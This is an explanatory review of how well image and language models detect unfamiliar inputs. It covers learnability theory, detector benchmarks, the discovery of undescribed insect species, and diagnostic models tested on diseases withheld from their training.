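Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether a training procedure can approach the best possible detector as it receives more familiar examples. They call detection learnable if a procedure $A$, trained on a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples, satisfies

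$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every situation $D$ in a permitted set. A situation consists of a familiar source, an unknown source and a base rate. $R_D$ is the average penalty for mistakes, and the second term is the lowest penalty that any detector $h$ of the chosen type could achieve.

Detection is not learnable if it must work in every possible situation. Suppose some foxes look exactly like dogs in photographs. The best detector accepts those pictures as dogs if foxes are rare and rejects them if foxes are common. Dog photographs don't show how common foxes are, so no procedure trained only on them can be right in both situations.

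Excluding such overlaps does not always help. Any finite collection of dog pictures leaves gaps, and the collection alone cannot establish whether a gap belongs to dogs not yet photographed or to another animal. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures even at CIFAR size, so meeting it helps little in practice.

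They also proved positive results for narrower settings. With a limited number of familiar sources and bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when some detector of the chosen type can come arbitrarily close to the best result on the familiar data and on all the permitted unknowns at once. That condition is realistic when the new pictures look clearly different from the familiar ones. The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector, but they still allow a good one for a particular job. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data required can vary between situations.

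Another theorem concerns confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLUs, very common components that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If someone multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits are

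$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

with a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Suppose the "dog" logit is $0.3\alpha + 1$ and the "cat" logit is $0.1\alpha + 2$. At $\alpha = 1$ the classifier gives "cat" 69%. At $\alpha = 50$ it gives "dog" 99.99%, and the figure keeps approaching 100% as the input moves further from anything in the training data.

The proof assumes that no two categories have identical rows in $V$, and it covers almost every direction. But it describes inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. A photograph of a fox is not far away in this sense, so the theorem does not predict how the classifier will treat it. The theorem also concerns softmax confidence, so it does not apply to a detector that measures distance in the input itself. For bounded inputs such as pictures, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that lowers confidence away from the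 data.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers. Distance methods, such as Mahalanobis distance, test whether a picture's features are far from those of the training pictures. Softmax and energy scores test whether the classifier is uncertain about which known label fits. Neither tests whether the picture comes from a new category, and training a classifier only on known categories does not reward features that would connect either test to that question.

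One test of distance methods used a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When the network was given dogs, their features almost completely overlapped with the cats', since nothing in training had required it to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Using networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers measured how much of the detection failure came from lost information and how much from a poor choice of features. When they used the new pictures to pick the most useful features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the best features for one collection of new pictures made detection worse on others, so nobody could have picked them in advance. Even a detector trained on features from both familiar and new pictures made errors, which the researchers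 call irreducible. That detector was linear, so a more flexible one might avoid some of them.

A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about new ones. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects make classifiers uncertain, and they were hard to separate from photographs of new categories, with an AUROC of about 60%. Classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet category, as about familiar pictures. The problem also occurs with text: a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another failed to recognize more than 90% of the examples from two other collections of text as unfamiliar.

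Some researchers hope to do better by measuring only the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, for example by checking whether separately trained networks disagree. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulates. If the networks were trained on a million more photographs of cats and dogs, they would agree more closely about both, but foxes would be just as likely to appear among the images they have to classify.

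Adding an "other" category has the weakness that Bendale and Boult pointed out. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in "other" but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. A hospital that used it to detect new diseases might diagnose known ones less accurately after buying a new scanner.

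The scores still have some use. Unusual features and uncertain labels often accompany new things, which is why the better methods exceed 95% AUROC on clearly different pictures. But Li and colleagues argue that this connection is accidental, so a good result on one set of unknowns gives no assurance about the next.

### More accurate classifiers

Vaze and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?*, found that networks that classified known categories more accurately were also better at rejecting unknown ones. If this held generally, developers could improve novelty detection just by making classifiers more accurate on known categories.

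Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the idea on 56 networks that had the same architecture, ResNet-50, and the same training data, ImageNet, but were trained by different methods. They ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight collections of new pictures. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version. The rank correlation in that range was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Above 76% the correlation was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04.

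The decline is slight, so it is safer to conclude that extra accuracy stopped helping than that it did harm. Many of the less accurate networks had also been trained to resist deliberately manipulated pictures, so the early improvement partly reflects the difference between that training and ordinary training.

The two studies are compatible. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the earlier work compared networks of different designs and sizes and used only a few simple detectors. A larger network may classify better and compute richer features. Techniques that raise a network's accuracy without changing its design or size, such as training on blends of two pictures, can compress its features and make those of new pictures overlap more with those of familiar ones.

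Part of the apparent benefit also comes from fewer mistakes on familiar pictures. The top softmax probability separated new pictures from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 68%. A more accurate classifier makes fewer such mistakes, so this detector's results improve even if it gets no better at recognizing new pictures. GRAM, a method that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored about 90% in both comparisons.

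How well a detector worked depended on the network it was paired with. ReAct and SCALE did very well on the standard ResNet-50 but lost much of their advantage on some of the other networks. A company that replaces its classifier with a more accurate one therefore has to test its detector again. These results come from one architecture, although a smaller check on vision transformers, another type of network, gave similar results.

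### Models trained on the internet

Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a very large image model trained on a large share of the internet's pictures, so it has seen most things that people photograph. It did better than smaller models, but when the new categories resembled those of ImageNet, more than 5% of the error remained irreducible by their measure.

Vision-language models have an additional problem, because the user has to supply a list of labels. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers and object detectors and found that they often gave a listed label to objects that were not on the list. A model trained on thousands of foxes can therefore still mislabel a fox if "fox" is not on the list.

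Miller and colleagues found that simply adding more labels to the list made both classification and the rejection of unknowns worse. Each added label is another possible wrong answer for a familiar picture. In the earlier CLIP example, a picture of a dog had similarities of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat", and "dog" got 99.8%. If the list also includes "wolf", with a similarity of 0.275, "dog" drops to 62%. That is lower than the 88% the airplane got with the short list, so a threshold high enough to reject the airplane would now reject the dog too.

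NegLabel, which also adds words, reported large improvements. The findings probably differ because NegLabel adds only words far in meaning from the known categories and was tested mostly on unrelated pictures. Its selection rule would tend to exclude "wolf", which keeps that word from lowering the dog's score but also removes the best label for a wolf.

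## Undescribed insects: image models tested on new species

Biologists estimate that more than 80% of insect species have no scientific description, so a camera in a rainforest regularly photographs insects that are in no field guide. This makes insects a harder test for image models than familiar animals such as foxes and wolves. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open-Insect* that classifiers also receive images of many described species that are missing from their training data. Of the roughly 2 million named species, only 65% have any record in GBIF, a public database that supplies much of the training material. Many classifiers also cover only the species on a regional checklist.

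### Nearby species are harder to detect

Chen and colleagues compared 38 detection methods, including two of their own, on photographs of moths. Moths fly to ultraviolet lamps, so automatic cameras can record them in large numbers, and experts can identify many of them by sight. The researchers trained separate classifiers for north-eastern North America (2,497 species), western Europe (2,603) and Central America (636).

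The researchers had very few pictures of truly new species, so they used three kinds of stand-ins. The first is local moths, which are described species that live in or just outside a region but are missing from the training data. The second is Australian moths, which simulate species that arrive from far away. The third is other arthropods that may turn up in front of a moth camera, mostly insects but also some spiders and their relatives.

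The table shows the AUROC of some of the methods in north-eastern North America.

| Method | Local moths | Australian moths | Other arthropods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability (2016) | 86.7% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| ODIN (2017) | 84.7% | 91.5% | 89.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | 73.6% | 79.2% | 94.4% |
| Energy (2020) | 72.8% | 78.2% | 91.0% |
| ReAct (2021) | 73.1% | 79.9% | 91.1% |
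| GradNorm (2021) | 49.3% | 52.0% | 22.9% |
| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 64.3% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| ASH (2022) | 72.5% | 78.0% | 91.5% |

Every method in the table did worse on local moths than on Australian ones. Three quarters of the local species share a genus with a species in the training data, compared with 12% of the Australian species, and moths of the same genus tend to look alike. This is a problem for biologists, because an undescribed moth in a well-studied region is likely to have close relatives in the training data.

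Top softmax probability, the oldest and simplest method in the table, also did best on both groups of moths, although energy and its successors had clearly beaten it on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues do not explain this, but look-alike species may be the reason. Suppose an unknown moth resembles three known species and produces logits of 9, 9 and 8, while a known moth produces 10, 3 and 2. Their energies are nearly the same, at −9.9 and −10.0. But the top softmax probability is 42% for the unknown moth and 99.9% for the known one, because the three species that resemble the unknown moth split the probability. The results for Central America fit this explanation. With only 636 known species, there are fewer look-alikes, and energy was nearly as good as softmax on local moths (85.3% against 86.7%).

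If this is right, softmax detects ambiguity between known species, and new moth species happen to look ambiguous in this way. It would fail on a new species that closely resembles just one known species.

Some methods did worse than guessing. DICE, which ignores the less important connections in a network's last layer, had an AUROC of 23% on local moths in Central America. Reversing its scores would give 77%, but a user without labelled examples of new species could not know to reverse them. The nearest-neighbour method's AUROC on local moths varied across three copies of the North American classifier that Chen and colleagues had trained in the same way. It was 77% with two copies and 39% with the third.

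The researchers also checked whether detectors relied on the background instead of the insect. On a smaller set of pictures, softmax had an AUROC of 80%. This fell to 76% when they covered the background and to 47% when they covered the moth, so the useful information was mostly in the moth.

### Choosing better outliers

Training with sample outliers helped if the outliers were also moths. For Central America, Chen and colleagues used 80,000 pictures of 4,000 moth species that were in neither the training categories nor the test sets. They also removed every genus that appeared only among the test unknowns, so that a classifier couldn't learn to reject the whole genus.

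Energy training with these moths gave an AUROC of 90.1% on local moths. When the researchers replaced them with TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, the AUROC was 85.3%, the same as the energy score without any outliers. But TinyImageNet did better on other arthropods (93.9% against 91.3%), so the choice of outliers depends on which unknowns matter most to the user. With the total number of pictures fixed, spreading them over more species also improved the detection of local moths.

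The gain was much smaller where the classifier had plenty of training data. In North America, the best method with outliers beat the best method without them by less than a point, and in western Europe, outliers did not help with local moths.

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses moth outliers more selectively. It finds the known species that each outlier resembles most, then trains a separate boundary around each of those species. Most methods instead test whether a picture is unlike the known species as a whole. With CUBE, a new moth that looks like one known species can fall outside that species' boundary, even if it is close to the known species in general.

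CUBE reached 95.8% on local moths in Central America, but most of the improvement over the 2025 results came from the newer network and larger pictures (224 pixels across instead of 126) that Tan and colleagues used. This network scored 92.9% without any outliers. One of Chen and colleagues' methods scored 95.0% on the same network, so CUBE itself added less than a point.

A version that also uses the location of each photograph scored 99.7% on Australian moths, up from 98.7%. That figure probably overstates its ability to detect unfamiliar species. If most of those pictures come from Australia, their coordinates reveal that the moths are foreign, but a moth introduced to Central America would be photographed there, and its coordinates would look normal.

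### The pictures from Barro Colorado Island

Chen and colleagues also had 197 pictures of moths from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, covering 133 species missing from the training data. Judging by their DNA, 59 of these species are probably new to science. Methods that did well on the local stand-ins, which were described species from nearby, also tended to flag more of the island's moths at a false positive rate of 5%. This is good evidence that such species can stand in for undescribed ones, although 197 pictures from one island is a small sample.

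The island results also show that most of a good detector's flags can be wrong when new species are rare. CUBE had an AUROC of 96.1% on these pictures, but Tan and colleagues report an average precision of only 38.8%. Average precision is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. The test probably included 18,163 pictures of known species, about 92 for every picture of a new one. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 900 of the known pictures, so even if it caught all 197 new ones, fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Adding location made CUBE slightly worse here.

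Species missing from the training data may be much more common than this in an actual rainforest. The Central American classifier covers 636 moth species, and the local test set alone contains another 1,724. A biologist there would get fewer false alarms, but many correct flags would be for species that already have names. Of the 133 species from the island, 74 were missing from the training data but were not likely discoveries. Even a perfect detector would have flagged them along with the 59 likely discoveries.

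### Letting a model answer "Unknown"

General vision-language models have no fixed list of species and can answer in words. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi et al., 2025) tested twelve of them on 200 pictures of 100 known insect species and 237 pictures of 100 "novel" ones. The novel insects came mostly from light traps in Ecuador, Brazil and Panama. Each model was told to name the insect's order, family, genus and species, and to write "Unknown" at any level where it was not confident.

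"Novel" here means that the models had almost certainly seen few or no labelled pictures of the species in training. Chiranjeevi and colleagues do not claim that the species are new to science, and they accept that other experts might be able to name many of them.

| Model | Named a species for known insects | Counted as correct on novel insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
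| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.7% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0% | 87.8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Claude 3 Opus has one of the best scores in the right-hand column, but it never named a species for a known insect either, so its abstentions didn't help identify which insects were new. A biologist who gave it 10,000 photographs would get "Unknown" for all of them and still have to examine each one. The three lowest models in the table have the same score on novel insects, 208 pictures out of 237. A model that always writes "Unknown" would probably get that score, since experts had identified 12 of the 100 novel species and the scoring may have required a name for those.

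When any system that can abstain becomes more cautious, it declines to name more new things but also identifies fewer familiar ones, so both figures are needed to judge it. A model that abstained at random on half of all pictures would score about 50% in each column. GPT-4.1 did only a little better, with 61% and 55%.

Even 61% overstates how well GPT-4.1 handled known insects. The column counts any species name as a success, even a wrong one. GPT-4.1 scored zero for naming the correct species, and the best of the twelve models scored 3%. When a model can identify hardly any insects to species, "Unknown" mostly reflects its weak knowledge of insects and is poor evidence that the insect is new. Several models were much better at identifying an insect's order, the level that separates moths from beetles. An answer such as "moth, species unknown" can still help a museum send a picture to the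 right specialist.

An entomologist also reviewed some of the models' written explanations. One model labelled a moth *Rivula propinqualis*, citing its straw-yellow colour, resting posture and faint stripes. The entomologist at first found this plausible, then noticed that the wing spots were in slightly the wrong place and that *R. propinqualis* lives more than 1,000 km further north. The moth may be undescribed. It did have the features the model cited, but many unrelated moths share them. A less specialized reviewer could easily have accepted the label and recorded a possible new species as a known one.

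All twelve models are now out of date. Chiranjeevi and colleagues planned to replace a quarter of the pictures every three months, but their project page lists only one round of results.

*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) covers part of the same problem with bird photographs from which nobody can determine the species, for example because two species differ only in their calls. It tests ambiguity rejection rather than recognition of new species. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which later models have also replaced, were no better than chance at separating these photographs from answerable ones, and they named the right species in 10% and 13% of the answerable ones. Abstention can also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers rephrased the same instruction, the share of unanswerable photographs on which one smaller model abstained ranged from about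 3% to 23%.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available models. Accuracy fell from 72% for phylum, a very broad group such as the arthropods, to 12% for the scientific name. The best model got 27% of scientific names right, compared with 54% for BioCLIP-2, a model built for biology. General models can also invent species names, which a classifier with a fixed list cannot do. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), 6% to 10% of small models' free-form responses were well-formed names of species that do not exist. Someone who searched for such a name and found nothing might think they had discovered a new species.

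### DeepTaxon: new means missing from the index

*DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model look up species in an index of 400,000 labelled pictures of 10,000 species. For each new picture, the system retrieves the 16 species that look most similar, with four pictures of each. A vision-language model then compares them with the new picture, writes out its reasoning, and either chooses one of the 16 or outputs "Discovery".

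Under this definition, a species is new if the index does not contain enough evidence to identify it. A biologist can check that claim more easily by looking at the same 16 candidates and judging the comparison. The system can also cover a new subject without retraining. When Wang and colleagues gave it an index of flowers, it identified 99% of flowers from 102 categories. In principle, researchers could add a newly described moth to the index as soon as they had a few labelled pictures of it.

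During training, Wang and colleagues labelled a picture as a discovery whenever the correct species was not among the retrieved candidates, even if it was elsewhere in the index. They deliberately used weaker search models to produce more of these examples. The model therefore learned to answer "Discovery" when no candidate matches, which can mean either that the species is missing from the index or that the search failed to find it.

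On the 10,000 indexed species, DeepTaxon named 60% of pictures correctly, compared with 35% for simply choosing the most similar species. The other 40% received either a wrong name or a mistaken "Discovery". For things missing from the index, the share it flagged depended on how different they were:

| Pictures missing from the index | Flagged as "Discovery" |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | 99.9% |
| Cars | 99.8% |
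| Food | 95.7% |
| Flowers | 49.4% |
| Dogs | 42.9% |
| Butterflies | 15.6% |

DeepTaxon flagged about one in six of the missing butterflies and gave the rest a familiar name. The same vision-language model had flagged 13.2% of them before any special training. The training therefore barely helped where a biologist would need it most, since aircraft are not a realistic problem in an insect survey.

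Wang and colleagues also measured the trade-off for an ordinary softmax threshold. When they set it so that no correct identifications were lost, it flagged 0.4% of the butterflies from the missing species. When they let accuracy on known species fall from 39.3% to 38.2%, it flagged 9.2%. For aircraft, the same small loss of accuracy raised the share flagged from 59% to 93%.

### From a flag to a named species

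When a model flags a photograph as a possible new species, somebody usually still has to catch the animal so that biologists can dissect it or sequence its DNA. Biologists then often compare its DNA barcode, a short stretch of DNA, with a reference database. Chen and colleagues counted a moth from Barro Colorado Island as probably undescribed if its barcode differed by more than 1.5% from the closest match in the Barcode of Life database, and some differed by more than 7%.

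The 1.5% cutoff is a common convention for telling closely related species apart, but it cannot show on its own that an insect is undescribed. Barcode databases include only species that someone has sequenced, so if a biologist named a moth a century ago but nobody has sequenced it, its barcode will look as new as that of an undescribed species. Taxonomists, the specialists who classify and name species, have to rule this out by comparing the insect with museum specimens and older descriptions. They also prefer to examine several individuals, since one odd moth may only be an unusual member of a known species.

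Taxonomists name a new species by publishing a description and designating a type specimen, the physical example to which the name permanently belongs. Until they do, there is no agreed label for a classifier to learn. Developers also need images of the species, and Chen and colleagues left out species with fewer than five usable images.

There are few taxonomists, and a camera trap can take pictures much faster than they can check them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms manageable, even though this will leave some new species unflagged. Chiranjeevi and colleagues propose using vision-language models to decide which specimens an expert should examine first. The 59 species from Barro Colorado Island already had photographs and DNA sequences when *Open-Insect* came out, but none had been formally described.

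## Diagnostic models shown diseases they were not trained on

Researchers can't test a diagnostic model on an undiscovered disease, so they withhold a known one from the training data and then show the model patients who have it, much as the moth researchers used described species in place of undescribed ones. This lets them check every answer, but they also know which disease they are looking for, and that knowledge can influence how they design the test.

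### SARS, MERS and COVID-19 as unknown diseases

Chharia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis*, trained a model on chest X-rays of healthy lungs and of bacterial pneumonia. They then gave it scans from patients with SARS, MERS and COVID-19. An image network first reduces each scan to 512 features. The model encloses the training scans of each category in boxes, which have a minimum and a maximum for every feature. A scan inside a category's box has a membership of 1 in that category, and the membership falls as the scan gets further from the box. If $\mu_i(x)$ is the membership of scan $x$ in category $i$, the model reports a new disease when

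$$\max_i \mu_i(x) < T$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, the memberships don't have to sum to one, so a scan can have a low membership in both categories.

Chharia and colleagues report that the model detected all three diseases, and they suggest that such models could give early warning of a pandemic. However, they used each disease's own scans to set its threshold $T$, which was 0.45 for MERS, 0.50 for SARS and 0.70 for COVID-19. A scan with a top membership of 0.6 would count as new in the COVID-19 experiment but familiar in the SARS experiment. A hospital trying to detect an unknown disease would have to choose one threshold in advance, without any scans of that disease.

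*COVID-19-CT-CXR* describes a stricter design. Its model trained only on 37,829 X-rays without COVID-19, to learn what such scans look like. In a test on 184 scans with COVID-19 and 184 without, it had an AUROC of 83%. It flagged 77% of the COVID-19 scans, and 77% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would be lower if fewer than half of the scans showed the disease. The results imply a false positive rate of about 23%, so if one patient in 100 had COVID-19, about one flag in 31 would be correct.

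Training on examples of a related disease can help, as training on moth outliers did with moths. *Anomaly Detection Approach to Identify Early Cases in a Pandemic* (2020) describes a system called CAAD. Adding examples of viral pneumonia to its training data raised its AUROC from 83.6% to 87.4%.

### The disease or the hospital?

The COVID-19 scans in *COVID-19-CT-CXR* came from published articles, and the other scans from a collection at the US National Institutes of Health. Chharia and colleagues also combined two public collections, one of which consisted of COVID-19 images, judging by its name. Scans from different places can differ in sharpness, contrast, cropping and the position of the patient. A detector that flags anything unusual may respond to those differences without detecting the disease.

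There is good evidence that ordinary classifiers trained to recognize COVID-19 relied on features unrelated to the disease. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs. Classifiers trained on these images did about as well as those trained on the full X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models relied on such unrelated features and failed when tested in new hospitals.

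Better data can reduce the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast alone helped separate COVID-19 scans from others in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists. The same checks revealed no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

These studies examined classifiers that had seen COVID-19 in training, but novelty detectors may be more prone to the same mistake because they aren't trained on which differences matter. They are also very good at detecting images from an obviously different source. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested a standard chest X-ray classifier on pictures of other body parts and everyday objects. On its own, the classifier could not separate them from chest X-rays (an AUROC of 50%). Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC to 98.2%, and a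 method trained with sample outliers reached 99.9%.

The results are very different when the familiar and withheld diseases come from the same collection. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020), Cao, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten chest conditions and withheld four others, including collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. They tuned each detector on one withheld condition and tested it on the other three. Many of the detectors could reject unrelated pictures and wrongly taken X-rays, but none did significantly better than guessing on the withheld diseases across repeated trials. An experiment with side-view X-rays from another collection had the same result.

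A model may also mistake a new disease for good health. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained models on three common chest diseases and a "no disease" category, and withheld six other diseases from the same collection. The models tended to label patients who had only a withheld disease as "no disease". This can be more dangerous than naming the wrong disease, because a doctor may then stop looking for a cause.

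The measured effect was modest, however. For patients with only withheld diseases, the model's AUROC for separating sick from healthy people was 2.8 points lower than that of a model trained with pictures of those diseases but without their names. Shi and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the network's features, and it detected the withheld diseases with an AUROC of 87%. This classifier needed labelled examples of the diseases, so someone would have to recognize a new disease before it could be trained to detect it.

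### Flagging scans as abnormal

Another approach is to ask only whether a scan looks abnormal. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues trained a Google system to do this on about 250,000 X-rays from India (*Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, 2021). They removed all known cases of tuberculosis, and the collection contained no COVID-19. The system separated patients with tuberculosis from those without it with an AUROC of 95% in one test collection and 97% in another. For COVID-19, the figures were 68% and 65%. Each of the four test collections came from a single hospital and included patients with and without the disease, so differences between hospitals could not explain the results.

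The system separated normal from abnormal scans in the COVID-19 collections with an AUROC of 86%. Its figures for COVID-19 itself were low, but many patients without COVID-19 had other abnormalities that the system was supposed to flag. An "abnormal" result covers too many familiar problems to identify one new disease.

The threshold was also difficult to set. At a sensitive setting, the system flagged 97% of the COVID-19 patients in the larger collection, but it also flagged 94% of all patients. Nabulsi and colleagues report that it flagged 95% of 21 patients whose first laboratory test had wrongly come back negative. If they used the same setting, that is barely above the 94% flagged overall. Still, a system like this could bring an unusual scan to a radiologist sooner. In a simulation, putting the flagged scans first shortened the wait for abnormal cases by 7–28%.

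A commercial system made by Lunit shows how a correct label can leave a new disease unrecognized. It had not been trained on COVID-19, and its categories were nodules or masses, infiltrates (hazy patches in the lungs) and collapsed lungs. *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* describes a patient with COVID-19 in whom the system detected infiltrates, with a score of 56%. None of the doctors outside radiology noticed the abnormality unaided, but four did with the system's help. The software helped doctors read the scan but did not indicate a new disease, just as a diagnosis of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia in 1981 was correct but did not identify AIDS. A program that reads one scan at a time also cannot detect that several members of a family have the same patches, as Zhang Jixian did in Wuhan.

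### Skin conditions absent from training

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) studied rare skin conditions. Their collection contained 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with up to six photographs each. Twenty-six conditions had at least 100 cases each, and the other 199 were too rare for the classifier to learn reliably. In the wider set of cases from which the data came, such rare conditions together accounted for about 20% of patients. Because unfamiliar conditions are much more common here than a new pandemic disease would be, a larger share of alarms would be correct.

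The researchers divided the rare conditions into three groups, using 68 as sample outliers in training, 66 to choose settings, and 65 for the final test. No rare condition appeared in more than one group, so the classifier could not do well on the final test by memorizing the outliers from training.

Their best single method gave each of the 68 training outliers its own category instead of putting them all in one called "other". The novelty score is the total probability of those categories:

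$$U(x) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{rare}} p(c \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives an unfamiliar rash a 6% probability for each of ten rare conditions, no single one is likely, but the novelty score is their sum, 60%. Training rewards the classifier for naming the right condition and, with a smaller weight, for telling rare conditions from common ones. The second reward matters because none of the conditions in the test has its own category.

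| Method | AUROC for absent conditions | Accuracy on the 26 known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Top softmax probability | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One "other" category | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Separate rare categories, with the added reward | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Five such models combined | 83.0% | 76.3% |

The separate-category method improved as the outliers in training became more varied. Its AUROC was 73.1% with 17 rare conditions and was still rising at 68. Familiar conditions and those absent from training came from the same collection, so the classifier had less opportunity to rely on a photograph's source than in the coronavirus experiments.

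Even the combined models made many mistakes. With a threshold that correctly handled 95% of one group, either the familiar conditions or those absent from training, they misjudged 61% of the other. The 65 absent conditions were also new only to the classifier, since dermatologists had already named them all.

### Removing the right answer from an exam

A language model has no fixed list of diseases to choose from, so in principle it can answer that a case fits none of the diseases in its training data. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam, and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer for 68 of them. Six models, instructed to reason step by step,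 answered both versions of those 68 questions.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two models built for extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. The others often chose a familiar wrong answer even though "none" was an option.

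Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the problem. That is plausible, especially if the models had seen the original questions in training. But exam writers seldom make "none of the above" the right answer, so the models may have learned to avoid it. No doctors took the altered exam for comparison. The missing answers were also routine medical knowledge. In the example Bedi and colleagues print, the right response was to reassure the patient. With only 68 questions, small differences between models mean little, and newer models have replaced all six.

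### Lists of possible diagnoses

Before doctors conclude that a disease is unexplained, they usually list the diseases that could cause the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and rule them out. If the list is incomplete, ruling out everything on it is weak evidence of a new disease.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, revealing each case one stage at a time. The models did best on the final diagnosis, after receiving the examination and test results, and worst on the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%.

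That figure needs some care, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose the right list is pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. A model that lists those three and asthma fails, and so does one that lists only the first two. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time:

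$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

A model can therefore fail 80% of the time and still produce mostly sensible lists. The models averaged between 81% and 90% accuracy across all question types.

Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. Settling early would be a serious weakness with a new disease, because the first plausible answer would be a familiar one. But the failure rate alone can't show that models settle too early, because a model that lists too many diseases also fails. The study also didn't include doctors for comparison. The researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning setting, so the scores probably understate what the models could do in practice.

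Individual cases were also difficult for models in prenatal diagnosis, a more specialized field. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an exam in that field. Those two got every matching question right, and the models' overall scores approached those of experts. But on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than a chief physician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer than any model Rao and colleagues tested, but Anthropic has since released later versions.

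### Rare diseases are not new diseases

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is a US programme for patients whose illnesses other doctors have failed to explain. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave two models the intake summaries of 90 such patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The typical patient had gone 7.6 years without a diagnosis. GPT-4o listed the exact final diagnosis for 13.3% of the patients and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B for 10.0%, compared with 5.6% for the network's earlier clinical review. Only GPT-4o's advantage over the clinical review was statistically significant. Each of its lists took five seconds and cost about three cents, so they could be a useful starting point for a doctor.

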